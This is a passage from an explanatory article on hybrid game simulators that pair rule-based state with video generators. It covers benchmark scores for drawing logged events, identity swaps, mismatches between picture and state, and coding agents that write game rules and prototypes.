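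Generators draw the events that the rules produce correctly only some of the time. *PROWBench* (Huang, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by much of the team behind Programmable World Model, measured this step separately. It used programs to run 170 scenes and log every event, then gave the scenes to ten generators in whatever form each one accepts. An AI judge checked whether each logged event appeared with the right result. The highest average was 73 per cent of events on a set of 40 five-second clips, and 81 per cent on another set of 90.

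Dense information from an engine did not ensure success. Cosmos-Transfer2.5 received the depth and category of every part of the scene and placed objects fairly well, but it had the lowest event score on both sets, at 38 and 44 per cent. LingBot-World 2.0, which received the camera's path but not the objects' paths, had the highest event score on the first set but placed objects poorly. A model can therefore generate an event without putting it in the right place, and vice versa.

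Identity was another weak point. In a manual check of 62 scenes with several people, MiniMax-H3 swapped two people's appearances in 12. If the courier carries the key, such a swap could lead a player to follow the student instead. In a longer recording, a pedestrian left the view for 13 seconds. The overlap between the generated pedestrian and the correct position was about 0.6 before that, where 1 is perfect, and ranged from 0.34 to 0.01 across four generators afterwards. The program recorded the correct position throughout, but the generators did not reproduce it.

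These scores depend on the test. In the 20-scene gunfight test, Programmable World Model drew 85 per cent of the events, compared with 98 per cent of deaths in its own benchmark. The gunfight test is newer and requires both the shooting and the collapse to be visible. MiniMax-H3 drew 60 per cent, so Programmable World Model's special training helped considerably. Huang and colleagues have not yet compared their judge with human raters, so small differences between systems are unreliable.

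### When the picture and the state disagree

Suppose the ledger lists the chest as locked but the clip shows it open. The harness follows the ledger, so the program blocks any attempt to take the treasure. But the player has seen an open chest and will reasonably think the game is broken. The last frame of the faulty clip also becomes the starting picture for the next one, so the lid may stay open on screen for several turns.

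The harness normally makes one clip per turn and doesn't reject clips that break a rule. A developer could add a checker and generate a second clip whenever it rejects the first. If 5 per cent of clips are wrong, the checker catches nine in ten of those, and the game shows the second clip even if it is also wrong, then the player sees a wrong clip 0.7 per cent of the time. The player also waits longer whenever the checker rejects a clip.

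Reading the picture back into the state carries a different risk. The program rejects a reading that contradicts the rules, but it can accept a mistaken one that the rules permit. If a clip shows a rope slipping out of the player's bag, and the rules allow ropes to fall, the player could lose a rope that nobody dropped. *AgentGarten* (2026) describes an engine that never takes a generated frame as input, so drawing errors can't build up in the state. They can still affect what happens if a player or an artificial agent acts on a false picture.

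A drawback of a one-way design is that the game has no state for anything the generator invents. Marionette's training videos include companions and small monsters whose skeletons the team had not recorded, and the generator learned to add such characters. If a player swung a sword at one, the game would register nothing. In the harness, the vision-language model can propose adding what it detects to the state, if the game's definition has a place for it.

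### "This is only a game engine with a neural renderer"

This objection is largely right as a description of the hybrid simulator. The update rule is code, the state has named variables, and a saved game works as it does in an engine. The simulator's guarantees about the chest are the same as an engine's, and the generator adds nothing to them.

Chen and colleagues defend the generator on the grounds that an engine can draw only what its developers have prepared. In an open-ended game, a player might ask for a manta-shaped airship, and a video generator can draw one from a sentence and a few boxes. They accept that each generated frame takes more computation and arrives later than a conventionally drawn one. The two methods can also be combined. In *BWM-Forge* (2026), a coding agent builds the scene and its motion in Blender, a conventional 3D program, and the generator Seedance adds only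 visual detail.

The developer gives up the engine's reliable drawing. An engine that stores a lid as closed will draw it closed, but a generator may not. The generator also has to handle any physics that the code doesn't calculate. If a rule breaks a vase, the generator produces the motion of the pieces, with all the faults of generated collisions. Those faults are harmless while the pieces are decoration, but if one of them is supposed to cut a rope, the code has to calculate its path.

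### Who writes all the rules?

A designer can also object that a hybrid simulator handles only what somebody has written rules for. After a flood, for example, the torches stay lit in the simulator's state unless a rule puts them out. Game engines have always had the same limitation, which is why large games take years to make.

The usual reply is that AI can now write the rules. A coding agent based on the language model GLM-5.3 wrote the harness's game definitions, including those for the three longer episodes (an exploration game, a dating story and a duel). *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* describes IF:CARGO, a system that lets players state new rules in ordinary language. A language model translates each rule into commands from a restricted set, and the engine checks the commands before running them.

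The survey also reports AI systems building whole games. Playco used GPT-6 Astra, connected to a game engine, to turn one plain starting version into three playable prototypes with different themes. An engineer at Anthropic reported that Claude Fable 5.2 produced the first version of *Saltline*, a browser shooting game, from a single prompt in about eight hours without human feedback. Both are developers' own accounts of selected projects, so they show that this is possible but not how often it works.

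Writing a playable first version is also easier than getting every rule right. According to the survey, repeated revision of software and representative automated testing are less established than game playing. In Play2Code, one approach the survey describes, a second program plays the game in a browser and reports its observations to the coding agent. Such a tester can find a chest that opens without its key, but it is less likely to detect a missing rule for wet torches, because nothing in the game fails without it.

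Learning fills some of these gaps. Marionette's networks learned how a monster attacks from recorded play, so its developers didn't have to write that out. They wrote rules only for the two failures they could name and measure. But the motion networks cover a single type of monster, and each new type needs its own recordings and training. A rule such as "the chest needs a key" can be stated in a sentence and enforced with a line or two of code, so there is little reason to learn it from video.
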